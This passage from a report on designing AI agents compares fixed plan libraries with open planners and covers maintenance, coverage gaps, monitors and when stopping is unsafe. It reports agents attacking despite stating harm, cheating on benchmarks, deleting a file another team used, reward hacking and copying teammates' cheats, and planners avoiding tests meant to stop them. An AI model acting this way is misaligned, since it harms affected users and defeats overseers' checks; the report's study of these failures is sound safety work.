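For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. This supports Qi and colleagues' distinction between a rule that a model can state and a rule that something enforces. A plan library without the harmful actions would have prevented the incident, but so would cutting off the agents' internet access.

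Agents also misbehave in more ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

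The choice of model therefore makes a very large difference, but even 0.8% is a measured rate, not a guarantee. Cheating is also a problem for monitors with incomplete rules. A library agent doesn't search for ways around a rule, so it will exploit a gap only if someone wrote a plan that happens to do so. An open planner may find the gap because it offers the easiest way to reach the goal.

### Writing and maintaining the library

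Someone has to write every procedure in a library, though language models have made this easier. The two production blueprints are 332 and 290 lines long, and another, for employees' leave requests, is 87. Qiu and colleagues tracked 53 workflows that people wrote with a model's help, and more than 90% reached an acceptable version within five rounds of discussion. The standard was fairly low, since a blueprint only had to run correctly on a trial task and satisfy a reviewer.

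In some of the remaining cases, the company's rules contradicted each other, and the rules' owner had to resolve the conflict before anyone could write the blueprint. This took extra work, but an open planner might have chosen between the rules without telling anyone.

Software can also build most of a library. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a set of functions from training examples, tests them and revises them using a model's criticism. It then freezes the functions, and the agent can reach the data only by calling them. On TravelPlanner, this raised one model's pass rate from 15.3% to 55.9%. People would still need to review this fixed list of procedures before relying on it for safety.

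Blueprints need updating when the work changes, which limits Qiu and colleagues' argument that a team has to put in the effort of writing one only once. If the airline changes its refund policy, someone has to find every affected plan, edit it, test it and perhaps repeat a proof. Qiu and colleagues give no figures for maintenance, but their Android blueprint shows where some of the work arises. It relies on an index of the app's source code, and a crash in code missing from the index goes to a person. The blueprint does stop at a named step, so engineers can see what needs updating.

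Qi and colleagues suggest automating repairs. When a function fails its tests, a language model writes a replacement, and the program accepts the replacement if it passes every test. People have to maintain the tests, and a replacement may pass them without doing the job. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents under similar conditions. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Most agents also copied a teammate's cheat, even when it was labelled "rejected". An airline that used automatic repairs would need hidden tests, or a separate check that every new plan still looks for flown segments before cancelling.

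### Situations nobody foresaw

A library's coverage is the share of situations for which it has a suitable plan. Coverage is hard to measure in advance because the situations without a plan are the ones nobody thought of.

In production, engineers accept about 60% of the server-memory blueprint's draft reports unchanged and another 30% after a minor edit. The remaining 10% or so need more work or are unusable. The Android blueprint sends about 85% of its reports to the right team on the first attempt. It has no procedure for crashes in the app's native code, and it reports that gap instead of having the model guess. This evidence is indirect, and the figures don't separate gaps in the procedures from mistakes by the model, but they suggest that even a mature library needs people to deal with the cases it doesn't handle correctly.

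Gaps can occur even when the designers know all the rules. Qiu and colleagues attribute the blueprint's 336 violations of hard constraints to its focus on unstated rules, and say that more checks on the user's explicit requests would close the gap. Elsewhere, however, they say that the blueprint already encoded all the hard constraints. Such a gap only lowers the score on a benchmark, but in a deployed system it may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

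The airline could let the agent plan from first principles when no written plan applies. The agent could then handle more cases, but it might also make a plan that avoids a test meant to stop it.

### When stopping is unsafe

An agent with no applicable plan usually does nothing, which is often the right response. Yuan and colleagues tested a travel planner that turns the user's request into formal constraints and passes them to a solver. It produced a plan for 90% of tasks and a fully acceptable plan for 85%, so about 94% of the plans it delivered were fully acceptable. Their own system delivered a plan every time, and 91.67% were acceptable. A traveller who can easily get help elsewhere might still prefer the solver, because no itinerary is better than a bad one that gets booked.

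Doing nothing is worse if the agent has already changed something, as when it has cancelled R8 but not yet repaid the customer. The designer could add a plan for this case:

```
PLAN repay_by_staff
  event:    new goal repay(R)
  context:  every other way of repaying R has failed
  body:     send R to the refunds team
```

This works only if the platform records which plans have failed, and not every platform does. It also requires the refunds team to read its messages.

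Handing control to a person works only if the person has time to respond. At 90 km/h, a vehicle in Kamali and colleagues' platoon covers the gap ahead of it in 0.2 seconds. If messages stop arriving, a follower can't safely carry on as before while its driver works out what has happened. It needs procedures for late or lost messages. The AJPF proof left these out, so the version of the agent that was easiest to verify lacked the plans it would need most in an emergency.

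An open planner might improvise a response nobody had written, but its success rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how it would behave in an emergency. A monitor can also leave the planner with no permitted action. A shield can avoid this by stopping the agent from starting a task it may be unable to finish, and look-ahead can do the same for a library agent. Neither method helps when the agent must respond to a danger it did not cause, such as a platoon losing contact with its leader.
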